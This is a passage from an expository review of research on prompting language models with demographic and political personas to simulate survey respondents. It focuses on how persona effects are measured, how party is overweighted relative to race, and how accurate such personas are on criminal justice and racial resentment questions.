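Weighting corrects the mix of personas but not their answers. If half of real conservatives support the reform, the true figure is 65 per cent, and weighting the personas to match the population will not produce it. In their own study, Chen and colleagues found that weighting barely changed the distance between the models' answers and the public's.

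### Five ways to describe the same person

Researchers have written personas in several forms. The table uses invented wording to show five of these forms for the same person, a 45-year-old Black Republican woman.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare label | "Answer from the perspective of a Republican." |
| "You are" | "You are a 45-year-old Black woman. You are a Republican." |
| Third person | "The respondent is a 45-year-old Black woman and a Republican. Which answer would she choose?" |
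| Interview | The question "Which party do you identify with?" and the answer "Republican", followed by similar pairs for age, race and sex |
| Life story | "I grew up in Macon, where my mother ran a hair salon. I started voting Republican after I opened a shop of my own…" |

A prompt that gives only a label leaves the model to fill in everything else about the person. Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with short biographies in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*. They asked four models to rate moral statements from the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology, "while not centering or emphasizing this theme". In another version, the model took on a specific persona, such as John Davidson, a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa.

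The biographies made the conservative answers less realistic. On statements about respect for authority, the average gap between the models and real conservatives was 0.44 points on a six-point scale with the label and 1.38 with the biographies. Stereotyping may explain part of this, but each biography changed many things at once, so the experiment can't show which detail was responsible. Some of the biographies were also odd choices, such as one meant to reflect typical American liberals that described a technology founder in Singapore.

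"You are" prompts usually list a person's traits in plain sentences, which can reveal the person's politics even without naming a party. One persona in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) is a 32-year-old white woman from California with a graduate degree who hates Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association. Her vote would be easy to guess even without a party label, so the study removes the label, the past vote and the statements of love or hate separately.

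Chen and colleagues used the third-person form with a bulleted list of traits. When they rewrote the same traits as a sentence, about 9 per cent of the predictions from two Claude models changed. Running the same prompt twice changed only 1 to 3 per cent, so most of those changes came from the layout.

The interview form can draw on a questionnaire, as in the table, or on a transcript of a real conversation. Fröhling and colleagues summarise work by Joon Sung Park and others, who found that personas built from interviews predicted people's survey answers best. Personas built from the same people's answers to structured surveys did about as well, but those containing only age, gender, race and ideology did much worse. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from knowing more about the person rather than from the conversational form.

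Life stories are the persona prompts that take the most work to prepare. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) collected about 10,000 of them by giving base models the prompt "Tell me about yourself". The researchers used base models because tuned ones gave short, vague replies. A story may never mention the narrator's party or race, so they added each story to a prompt, asked the model each demographic question several times, and used the answers to estimate the probability of each trait.

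They used these probabilities to pair stories with real respondents. If a story's narrator has a 0.8 probability of being a woman, 0.5 of being Black and 0.4 of being a Republican, the story's score for a Black Republican woman is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16. An algorithm then looked for the set of pairs with the highest total score. On three American Trends Panel surveys, the stories brought the models' answers up to 18 per cent closer to people's answers than earlier personas had.

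A later version of the method, in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), first checks whether the story states a trait outright. A narrator who writes "I am a proud Democrat" is labeled a Democrat with certainty, and the model estimates probabilities only for traits the story leaves out. Mistakes at this step put stories in the wrong groups. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that such errors were a major obstacle when researchers had to infer people's traits.

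### Measuring the effect of one trait

Comparing whole personas can't show which trait made the difference. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, therefore compare two prompts that differ in one trait only. They calculate the log odds of one answer under each prompt and subtract:

persona effect = log odds with the first value of the trait − log odds with the second value

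In an invented example, a model supports a proposal to end mandatory minimum sentences for non-violent drug offenders 90 per cent of the time when told to answer as a liberal and 30 per cent when told to answer as a conservative, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. In a second pair of prompts, it supports the proposal 85 per cent of the time when told to answer as a Black respondent and 78 per cent when told to answer as a white one.

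| Trait | First value | Second value | Persona effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Liberal: ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 | Conservative: ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85 | 3.04 |
| Race | Black: ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 | White: ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27 | 0.47 |

Ideology has about six and a half times the effect of race, measured in log-odds. Changing "conservative" to "liberal" multiplies the odds of support by 21, while changing "white" to "Black" multiplies them by 1.6.

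A move from 98 to 99 per cent would be an effect of 0.70. This is bigger than the race effect in the table, although it changes only one answer in a hundred and the race effect changes seven, so it is safer to report the percentages as well.

Averaging a persona's effects over survey items can also mislead. A liberal persona might raise support for sentencing reform and lower support for putting more police on the street by the same amount. The average effect would be zero, although ideology changed both answers. To measure how strongly a trait affects answers, researchers have to average the absolute values of its effects.

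A trait's effect also depends on the rest of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested traits such as risk tolerance and religious belief, first alone and then within long profiles of invented people. In base models, a trait's effect in the profile was 2 to 10 per cent of its effect alone. If the ideology effect of 3.04 fell to a tenth, it would move an even split to about 58 per cent. They did not test party or race this way, and the effects of those traits may shrink less. Still, an effect measured with a one-line persona may be a poor guide to the effect in a silicon sample built from detailed personas.

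### Party and ideology against race, gender and age

Bang, Kim and Min (2026) provide the best evidence on current models in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They wrote "You are" prompts using the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys. Party accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's answers.

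The highest figure came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent with one party's positions, and the researchers tested it on only one of the surveys. But two smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B and Google's Gemma 4 26B, answered each question separately and still showed 2.5 to 4.3 times the human share.

Chen and colleagues found the same for ideology in four models from Anthropic and Meta. Political views account for about 10 per cent of the variation in real Americans' answers on whether men should work while women look after the home, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. The researchers also asked about the death penalty, but this measure couldn't be used for that question because it requires answers on an ordered scale, and the only options were "favor" and "oppose".

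Neither study fully separates the effect of a persona's party from that of its ideology, because the personas copy real people and most real Republicans also call themselves conservative. The share attributed to party therefore includes some of the effect of ideology, and vice versa. Separating the two would require including unusual combinations, such as liberal Republicans, in the same numbers as common ones.

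Earlier evidence suggested that demographic traits have weak effects. In 2024 Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier studied tasks in which people label text, for instance as offensive or not. Fröhling and colleagues report that traits such as age, gender and education usually explained less than 10 per cent of the differences between people's labels. A model that imitates people well should therefore show only small effects of those traits on such tasks.

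Fröhling and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Salvatore Giorgi and others in which models labelled and wrote texts using personas that stated age, gender, race, ideology and substance use. Ideology had the strongest influence and gender the weakest, with race somewhere in between.

Political traits are also the most useful for predicting votes. Suchecki and Florès describe a 2026 study of the 2024 presidential vote in ANES, in which adding attitudes such as party and ideology to the persona improved the predictions more than any other design choice. This is unsurprising because nearly all Republicans vote for the Republican candidate, but party predicts someone's view of body cameras much less well.

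Suchecki and Florès found that the persona trait closest in meaning to the question tended to influence the model's answer most. When they removed the most influential trait, the second most influential took its place for 13 of their 15 questions. Personal values, such as the importance of tradition or security, accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about seven-tenths of GPT-5-mini's, compared with a third of people's.

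If American survey questions work the same way, a persona's race could matter much more on the racial resentment scale than on federal crime spending, but the European study did not test this. None of these studies varied race and party separately on the same policing questions, so the finding that ideology matters more than race comes from questions on other subjects.

A demographic trait can also push answers in the wrong direction. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), a Korean experiment, compared 110 differences between demographic groups in the personas' answers with those in a real survey. The personas had the direction right in 49 cases and reversed it in 51, with ten ties. Even where the real gap exceeded five points, they had the direction right 14 times and reversed it 19 times.

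### Fifty-seven traits in seven pairs of models

Zhou and colleagues tested whether researchers could measure persona effects once and rely on them afterwards. They used 57 traits, including age, gender, sleep quality, religious belief and risk tolerance, but not race, party or ideology. They tested seven pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its tuned version. Each model had 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models came from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Tülu families, which anyone can download.

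The questions asked for opinions, decisions and judgements of other people's behaviour. One opinion question was whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. For each trait, the researchers compared the persona's effect on the base model's answers with its effect on the tuned model's answers.

Tuning changed the effects of personas unevenly. The average effect in a tuned model was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model, depending on the pair of models. In OLMo-3, from the Allen Institute for AI, the first stage of tuning strengthened the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of trait and question type, but the effects of gender shrank on all three question types.

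The researchers then tried to predict these changes on 45 new questions. The simplest rule multiplies every effect in the base model by the same number:

predicted effect after tuning = g × effect in the base model

A more detailed rule uses a separate g for each trait and type of question. If tuning strengthened or weakened all persona effects equally, the separate values would not help.

The separate multipliers reduced the error in six of the seven pairs, but the improvement was small, and it was statistically clear only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. In OLMo-3, the typical error fell from 1.05 to 1.01 in log odds. The multipliers therefore capture a real pattern, but most of the error remains.

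The second stage of tuning, which uses preferences between answers, was more uniform than the first. In the three model families where the researchers could examine the stages separately, a single multiplier removed 69 to 78 per cent of the error from assuming no change for the second stage, compared with 3 to 37 per cent for the first.

Multipliers from one model did little to help predict another model's answers. The researchers tried all 42 transfers between the pairs, adjusting the borrowed multipliers for the new model's overall strength of response. In 40 of the 42, the borrowed multipliers predicted worse than a single multiplier for all traits, and in 29 the difference was statistically clear. With a more flexible adjustment, they no longer did worse, but they still did not clearly improve predictions.

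Rewording the prompt also made the old multipliers less accurate. The new wording described the persona in the third person, as "Profile of the respondent", and asked for that respondent's choice. In all six pairs tested, multipliers fitted to the new wording predicted clearly better than the old ones, even after the old ones were adjusted for strength. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt reduced accuracy less, and the old multipliers often remained useful.

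For six tuned models, the researchers also used the effects from the old wording, unchanged, to predict the effects under the new one. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming that traits have no effect. Five models scored between 0.69 and 0.81, but Qwen3 scored only 0.28. Multiplying all of Qwen3's old effects by a single number raised its score to 0.81, so the rewording had mostly changed how strongly it responded to the traits. Rescaling usually improved the other models' scores much less.

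Researchers who find a strong effect of party with the prompt "You are a Republican" can't assume the effect will be the same size when the prompt is in the third person, or in the developer's next model. The evidence comes from small models that had to choose between two answers. Larger models may be more stable, but researchers would have to measure that.

### When a stronger response fits people worse

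Choosing the model whose answers change most with the persona can mean choosing one that fits people's answers worse. Zhou and colleagues made eight comparisons between versions of the same model, using the American Trends Panel answers that Santurkar and colleagues had compiled. In six, the version that responded more to personas fitted people's answers worse. In one it fitted better, and the remaining comparison was inconclusive.

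Their measure of fit heavily penalises confident mistakes. It takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each person's actual answer, averages over people and reverses the sign, so lower is better. Suppose 60 per cent of a group support a reform. A model that puts support at 99 per cent scores 1.85, far worse than the 0.69 for a model that puts it at 50 per cent, even though the first model correctly identifies which side the majority takes.

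This overconfidence explains most of the result. The researchers divided each model's log odds by a number chosen to fit people's answers. In the example, dividing by about 11 turns 99 per cent into 60. After this correction, the more responsive versions fitted almost as well as the others. The more responsive version was also the tuned one in all eight comparisons, so something else about tuning, rather than responsiveness, may have caused the poorer fit.

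The correction divides the log odds, so it can't change which group is more favourable. If a model makes churchgoers more favourable to a proposal than people who never attend, and the survey shows the opposite, the corrected answers still have the groups in the wrong order. The researchers checked 141 group differences that were large enough to measure reliably. Tuned models got the direction right in 57 to 70 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the researchers split the human respondents into two halves, the direction was the same in both halves 95 per cent of the time.

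Base models did about as badly, with 54 to 70 per cent, so tuning did not cause the problem. The groups in this test differed in religious attendance, marital status, volunteering, or whether they lived in a metropolitan area. Models may do better on groups that differ by party, which people discuss far more often in connection with political opinions.

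## Persona answers on race and criminal justice compared with real respondents

A persona can greatly change a model's answer without making it accurate. In Pew's 2021 survey, 77 per cent of Republicans and people leaning Republican favoured the death penalty for murder. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's replies favour it without a persona, and 98 per cent do when the model is told to answer as a Republican. The persona moves the result 88 points in the right direction, but leaves it 21 points too high.

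### Twenty groups and 84 questions

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 opinion questions from the 2022 CES, including questions on police, criminal justice and attitudes to race. They sorted the survey's respondents into twenty groups by race (white or non-white), gender (man or woman) and five levels of ideology. GPT-4o-mini answered each question twenty times as a member of each group, writing a justification before choosing an option.

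They also asked the model, in a single prompt without personas, to estimate what share of the group would choose each option.

The direct estimates were closer than the persona answers to the real answers in 77 per cent of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. Their normalised Wasserstein distance from the real answers averaged about 0.09, compared with about 0.20 for the persona answers, a difference of 0.107. On a question with two options, such as whether to create a national registry of police misconduct, a distance of 0.20 means the estimated level of support is wrong by 20 percentage points.

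GPT-4o-mini could therefore give more accurate information about these groups when asked directly than through its persona answers, so much of the error came from the persona method rather than from a lack of information about, for example, conservative white women's views. The model often gave the same persona answer all twenty times, even where the group was divided. The direct estimates may also have benefited from published summaries of the survey results, which the training data could have included because it runs to October 2023, seven months after the survey's release.

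Conservative groups were the hardest to estimate, even with the direct method. Gong and colleagues put each group's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the estimate was from it. The typical error was 0.147. The error was 0.065 larger for very conservative people than for moderates, 0.046 larger for conservative people, 0.013 larger for very liberal people and 0.008 larger for liberal people. This measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the estimates for conservatives were too conservative or too liberal.

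Race made little difference to the accuracy of the direct estimates. But the non-white group combines Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans, whose views on punishment differ. In Pew's survey, support for the death penalty was 7 percentage points lower among Black adults than among Hispanic adults. An estimate that is accurate for the whole group could therefore still be inaccurate for Black respondents.

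The direct method seemed to make smaller errors than average on questions about attitudes to race and gender. This finding is tentative because Gong and colleagues inferred it indirectly, from a link between features of a question's wording and the size of the error.

The researchers then asked whether a user could tell in advance which results to trust. For the direct estimates, a statistical model using only the question, the group and the form of the prompt explained about half of the variation in error on new questions. For the persona answers, similar models predicted the error less accurately than assuming the average error every time. Someone who runs personas on a new policing question therefore has little basis for judging whether the answers will be close to those of real respondents.

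### Three crime questions from ANES

In *LLM Validation Experiment Results*, GPT-4o-mini predicted people's answers about the death penalty, urban unrest and federal crime spending from their views on other subjects. The table compares the share of exactly correct predictions with the share expected from random guessing.

| Question | Other views only | Other views plus gender, age and education | Random guess |
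|---|---|---|---|
| Urban unrest (7 options) | 30.5% | 34.7% | 14% |
| Death penalty (4 options) | 47.5% | 46.6% | 25% |
| Federal crime spending (5 options) | 48.2% | 44.3% | 20% |

The predictions beat random guessing, but on every question more than half were wrong. For the death penalty, 80 to 85 per cent of predictions were within one step of the real answer. This is an easy standard to meet, because guessing "favor not strongly" for everyone would be within one step of every respondent except those who strongly oppose the death penalty.

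The page, which names no author, concludes that adding demographic details improves the predictions, but exact matches increased on only one of the three questions. The page reports a sample of 200, yet its percentages seem to be based on 141 people in the first version and 176 in the second, so some of the change may come from who was left out. These figures are at most weak evidence of how well a small model predicts views on crime.

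### Support for criminal justice reform in an experiment

Persona answers can be useful even when they are wrong on average. In *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025) combined persona answers with those of an experiment's real participants to get a more precise result from the same number of people.

One of their eight test cases measured support for criminal justice reform. Their appendix identifies it as an experiment by Eric Shuman and others, from research on how white Americans manage their racial identity. Participants saw an infographic about either the disadvantages of Black people or the advantages of white people. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with large-scale reform to address racial inequalities in the justice system. The data cover 1,623 participants.

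The researchers wrote a persona for each participant from details such as age, ethnicity, education, region, party, ideology, religion and income. One persona was a 41-year-old Asian man from New England with moderate views who was a "not so strong Democrat". Language models then predicted each participant's answer after each infographic, including the one the participant hadn't seen. The main experiments used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B.

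To estimate the average answer after one of the infographics, the method starts with the personas and corrects them using real people:

estimated average = average persona answer for all participants + average of (real answer − persona answer) for participants who saw that infographic

The experiment's effect is the difference between the estimates for the two infographics. A hypothetical example shows what happens when the personas are badly biased.

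| Participant | Real answer | Persona answer | Real minus persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| C | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| D | 5 | 7 | −2 |

The real average is 3 and the persona average is 5, so a silicon sample would overstate support for reform by two points on a seven-point scale. The correction subtracts those two points, which gives the real average of 3. The corrected estimate would still be 3 if only A and B had seen the infographic, whereas the plain average of their real answers would be 1.5. The personas help because their answers separate strong supporters of reform from opponents, and the correction removes their bias.

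In practice, the differences vary from person to person, and the estimate gains precision only to the extent that they vary less than the real answers do. De Bartolomeis and colleagues also include an estimate from an ordinary statistical model fitted to the participants' own traits and answers. They weight all the estimates to minimize the variance of the result, so a language model whose predictions are useless gets almost no weight.

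In the reform experiment, the method cut the variance by up to 37 per cent compared with subtracting one group's average answer from the other's. That figure overstates the language models' contribution, because knowing the participants' party and ideology helps even without them. The reduction was 5 to 12 per cent compared with two methods that already adjust for predicted answers, one of which also used GPT-4o. Since variance is inversely proportional to sample size, a 12 per cent reduction means that 88 participants give about the same precision as 100.

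The persona answers therefore contained some information about who supports reform that the simpler methods hadn't captured. GPT-4o is unlikely to have memorised that information, because the experiment's data came out in December 2024, after the model's last known training cutoff. But the gain in precision would be the same if every persona were two points too favourable. The researchers prove that their method stays valid however biased the predictions are, so its success can't show that the predictions are unbiased.

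Another of their test cases concerned racial discrimination in hiring. Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth had told participants about a study in which applicants with typically white names sent out ten CVs for each call from an employer. Half of the participants also learned that applicants with typically Black names needed fifteen. All 1,539 then rated how serious a problem labour-market discrimination against Black people is. Across four experiments, including this one, the method often reduced the variance by more than 20 per cent in small samples. In larger samples, its advantage over the ordinary statistical model was 3 to 6 per cent.

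### A racial resentment item

In *Survey Transfer Learning*, Amini (2025) found that a language model correctly predicted 62 per cent of individual respondents' answers to an item from the racial resentment scale. A small neural network, which Amini proposes as an alternative to language models, correctly predicted 76 to 83 per cent of answers on two such items.

The 62 per cent is hard to interpret because Amini doesn't name the language model, give the prompt or describe the sample of people whose answers the model predicted. Amini also doesn't specify which of the paper's two racial resentment items the model answered, the one on special favours or the one on slavery and discrimination.

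This last omission matters because Amini reports that the model predicted "agree" too often. Agreeing raises the resentment score on the first item but lowers it on the second, so the model may have made people look either more or less resentful than they are. Amini suggests that safeguards or biases in language models cause the errors. Safeguards against racist statements would presumably push answers away from resentment, which fits the excess agreement only if the item was the second one, on slavery.

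The published error rates give some idea of how large the excess was. The model correctly identified 68 per cent of the people who agreed and 56 per cent of those who disagreed, and 64 per cent of its "agree" predictions were right. For every 1,000 people, those rates imply roughly the following:

| | Model predicted "agree" | Model predicted "disagree" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person agreed | 364 | 171 | 535 |
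| Person disagreed | 205 | 260 | 465 |
| Total | 569 | 431 | 1,000 |

The model predicted that about 57 per cent of people would agree, and about 54 per cent did, so its estimate for the whole group was only 3 points off. But 376 of the 1,000 individual predictions were wrong. The group estimate was still close because the mistakes in one direction nearly cancelled those in the other. Always predicting "agree" would have been right 54 per cent of the time, and the model's individual predictions were only 8 or 9 points more accurate than that.

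The neural network had a large advantage because Amini trained it on thousands of real answers from the 2020 CES and adjusted it with answers from the 2020 ANES. Amini then tested it on people from ANES or the 2022 CES whose answers weren't in its training data. It learned how people answer racial resentment items based on traits such as party, race, age and education. The paper doesn't indicate that the language model had access to any such answers. Researchers who already have thousands of answers to an item should use them, but people turn to silicon samples mainly when they have none.

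The network wasn't clearly better than the language model at predicting totals for the whole group. Its predicted shares for ANES were off by 2.5 points on one resentment measure and 6.4 on the other, while the language model's error rates imply that it was off by 3 points. This comparison is loose because the samples may differ, but the language model's clear weakness was in predicting individuals' answers.

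Two of the paper's stronger claims go beyond its results. Amini writes that the network is more than 90 per cent accurate on the same outcomes, but the highest accuracy for racial resentment in the paper's tables is 83 per cent. Amini also presents the language model's result as evidence that such models struggle with sensitive questions, but the paper reports the model's accuracy on only one racial resentment item, without a less sensitive question for comparison.

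Both accuracy figures also come from a simplified task. The original item has five options, including "neither agree nor disagree". Amini reduced these to "agree" and "disagree", partly because the network did poorly on people who chose the neutral option. People with mixed feelings about race and effort are hard to predict from their party and age, and a two-option test hides much of that difficulty.

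### Prejudice or principle

Scholars disagree about what a racial resentment score measures, which affects how a model's score can be interpreted. Defenders of the scale argue that few Americans now say openly that Black people are inferior, so prejudice appears in a more acceptable form. In their view, someone who plays down discrimination and attributes Black Americans' disadvantage to lack of effort is expressing hostility by appealing to the value of hard work.

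Critics reply that a person can give the same answers out of principle. Someone who believes effort usually pays off and opposes special government help for anyone will agree that Black Americans should work their way up without special favours, and would get a high score without feeling any hostility.

If a respondent says that Black Americans should manage without special favours, and says the same of poor white Americans or recent immigrants, the answer looks more like a general belief. Prejudice becomes a better explanation if the respondent makes exceptions for other groups.

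The wording also affects how much opposition to government help can explain an answer. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reproduces items from a closely related test, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale. Its version of the statement about working their way up doesn't mention special favours, so it is harder to agree with purely out of opposition to government help. Another item asks how much of the country's racial tension Black people are responsible for creating, which is a question about blame that a belief in small government doesn't answer.

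In an experiment by Haaland and Roth, giving people the same information about discrimination in hiring brought their beliefs about its extent closer together, but not their support for policies to help Black Americans. So disagreement over those policies must have other sources besides beliefs about how common discrimination is. These could include principle or hostility, but the experiment doesn't show which.

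A language model may score low on racial resentment because it learned from research on discrimination, picked up a liberal view of government help, or was tuned to avoid statements that sound prejudiced. None of these is the same as lacking prejudice in the way a person might, and the model could still treat Black and white users differently in other tasks. Asking the same items about other groups would help show whether the score reflects something specific to race, as it would if the model rejected "try harder" for Black Americans but accepted it for poor white Americans.

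The dispute over what agreement measures matters less for judging whether a persona is accurate. If 60 per cent of Republicans agree with a statement, 60 per cent of Republican personas should too. But developers who regard agreement as racist may train a model to avoid it, and its Republican personas could then agree less often than real Republicans do. Their lower scores would make a silicon sample less accurate, even though they would look like an improvement on a bias test.

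### A racist-beliefs scale under 162 personas

*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) tested 162 personas on seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The personas were short prompts such as "You are a black person", and they covered races, religions, ideologies, professions and political figures. The models answered questionnaires on seven attitudes, including endorsement of racist beliefs. To reduce the influence of wording, the researchers asked each item in 31 versions and averaged the answers.

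Adding personas changed the scores more than rewording "You are a helpful assistant" thirty ways did, so the changes weren't just a reaction to different words. But few personas scored high on racist beliefs, and most scored about 3 or below on a scale that goes up to 5. The exceptions came from GPT-3.5, which scored 4.61 as Benito Mussolini, 4.32 as a "person with fascism ideology" and 4.08 as Adolf Hitler. The Hitler persona scored about half a point below the Mussolini persona, so the scores don't reflect much historical knowledge.

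Luz de Araujo and Roth tested whether attitudes correlated in the same way among personas as among 184 people who had answered the same questionnaires for an earlier study. They did not match personas to these people or compare the two groups' average scores. Among the people, for example, those with higher altruism scores tended to endorse racist beliefs less, and the same was true of the personas in every model except the smallest. Across the whole set of attitudes, those six models also resembled people more than randomly generated scores did.

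These correlations don't measure whether the personas' scores are too high or too low overall. They would all stay the same if every persona scored a full point lower on racist beliefs than the people it stood for.

The personas differed more clearly from people in a second task, in which both rated how offensive 626 tweets were. People who endorsed racist beliefs tended to rate tweets that targeted Black people as less offensive, and tweets written in African-American English as more offensive. Personas whose questionnaire answers scored higher for racist beliefs generally did not show this pattern, except those of one model, Gemma 7B.

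Refusals distort the results further. On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 refused to answer five times as often when given the persona "black person" as when given "african-american person". It refused 98 per cent of the time when playing Jörg Haider, an Austrian far-right politician, and 23 per cent of the time when playing the socialist Rosa Luxemburg. Across all tasks and models, the refusal rate was 9.0 per cent for "black person" and 4.3 per cent for "white person".

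The answers lost to refusals aren't random. If a model refuses most often for the personas it would have given high racism scores, the average of the remaining answers is too low. More refusals for Black personas would also leave Black Americans underrepresented in a silicon sample unless the researcher corrected for it. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may refuse in different cases, but any such study should report refusal rates by group, which are easy to count.

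### Persona tests on other subjects

Tests on a wider range of questions help show whether race and crime are unusually difficult. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) compared two small models with American respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values. They asked the models 31 questions with and without a persona, and built each persona from one respondent's age, gender, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. The table gives the share of model answers that exactly matched the respondent's.

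| Respondents | Llama-2-13B, no persona | Llama-2-13B, persona | Qwen3-4B, no persona | Qwen3-4B, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.0% | 36.6% | 39.1% | 39.8% |
| Black | 33.7% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| Hispanic | 35.5% | 35.7% | 37.1% | 38.1% |
| White | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.3% | 40.7% |

Random guessing would match 27 per cent. The personas made no reliable difference overall, so nearly all of the models' success came from giving answers common among Americans in general. Both models matched white respondents better than Black ones, and stating the respondent's ethnicity narrowed that gap by only about one point.

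The personas didn't include party or ideology, the traits that change models' answers most. Adding them might have helped, and larger models might have made better use of the details. Even so, the results are a reason to run every silicon sample a second time without personas, to check whether the personas improve the match with real people's answers.

Two reports from Verasight are also discouraging, though the company's business is surveying people, so it has an interest in the outcome. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Verasight asked 2,000 American adults questions that polling and market researchers had submitted in December 2025. A language model then predicted the same people's answers from their demographic traits. It failed to reproduce the pattern of human answers on either political or non-political questions.

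The other report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* by Morris, Leff and Enns, gives figures for a system called THESEUS. The system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, its error reached 12.8 points. Larger models and more data did not solve the problem.

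If the same holds for criminal justice, personas should do better on the death penalty, which pollsters have asked about for decades, than on whether police departments should receive surplus military equipment. A good result on the death penalty would then be weak evidence that personas do well on other criminal justice questions. Yet researchers are most likely to want a substitute for a poll when the question is less familiar.

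A persona that starts with the same opinion as a real respondent may still change it differently. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 registered voters discussed five policy areas. The voters answered the same questions before and after receiving balanced briefings. The researchers gave the briefings to personas matched to the voters on 13 traits, including party, race and education. The table shows the average change, on a scale from 0 to 10, for five questions about supporters of the other party. A positive change means more hostility.

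| Respondents | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile where real respondents became less hostile, among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. Personas from three other models moved in the same direction as respondents, but five to seven times as far. GPT-5.1 did better on policy, though its personas still moved in the opposite direction from respondents on 12 of 47 questions.

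The five policy areas did not include policing, but experiments on criminal justice often have the same form. Shuman and others, for example, measured how an infographic affects support for reform. Personas could replace the participants in that experiment only if they responded to the infographic as people do, which is harder than giving a typical Democrat's or Republican's opinion.

The real voters also met for discussion, while the personas only read the briefings, which might account for some of the difference. But discussion can't explain why the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less hostile to the other party when Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess. Their hostility fell by 0.75 points, more than three times the change in people who had spent their time on politics.

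## Exaggerated differences between groups and lost variety within them

A silicon sample can reproduce the overall result of a poll and still be badly wrong about every group in it. In this invented example, two parties of equal size answer a question about a sentencing reform:

| Support for the reform | Real respondents | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 98% |
| Republicans | 35% | 8% |
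| Everyone | 55% | 53% |
| Gap between the parties | 40 points | 90 points |

The personas overstate Democratic support by 23 points and understate Republican support by 27. Because the parties are the same size, these errors nearly cancel, and the overall figure is only two points off. In a state where 70 per cent of voters are Republicans, real support would be 47 per cent, but the persona estimate would be 35.

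The variance of the answers shows what has gone wrong. If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, the variance within a group is p(1 − p), where p is the share who support the reform. It is largest when the group splits evenly. For groups of equal size, the total variance has two parts:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + average of (p − overall share)²

The first part measures disagreement within the parties and the second measures the difference between them. For the real respondents, the first part is (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.65)/2, or 0.21. Each party is 0.20 away from the overall share, so the second part is 0.20², or 0.04.

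| Part of the variance | Real respondents | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Within the parties | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Between the parties | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Party accounts for 81 per cent of the variance among the personas, compared with 16 per cent among real respondents. Comparing only the average and overall spread of answers would miss this difference, because both are the same in the two groups.

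### The pattern in real surveys

Political scientists found this pattern in 2023, when they gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) the traits of 7,530 people who had taken part in ANES in 2016 or 2020. The model rated groups such as Republicans, Muslims and Black Americans on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Its averages for the whole sample were fairly close to the respondents' actual averages.

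The averages for smaller groups were worse, often by 10 to 20 points. Democratic personas felt warmer towards liberals and colder towards conservatives than real Democrats did. Republican personas were also too extreme, especially Black Republican ones. Within each group, the personas' ratings varied much less than real people's.

The researchers also ran regressions, which estimate how much an answer differs with one trait when the others stay the same. Of the estimates from the personas, 48 per cent differed significantly from those based on real people, and about a third of those that differed had the opposite sign. The estimates for ideology matched best, while those for traits such as age, race and income matched much less well. Someone studying how race relates to political attitudes could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion, even though the sample's averages looked right.

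Models newer than GPT-3.5 also exaggerate the differences between parties. In the surveys that Bang and colleagues simulated, the gap between Democratic and Republican personas was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one. GPT-6.1 Sol had the widest gap, and the spread of its answers within each party was only 41 per cent of the human level. The figures in the invented example are similar, at 2.25 times and about 47 per cent.

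The personas' opinions are also too consistent across issues. Their answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. Most people don't follow politics closely and tend to form opinions one issue at a time. For example, many Americans want both police reform and more police, and personas that keep to a party line will underrepresent this group.

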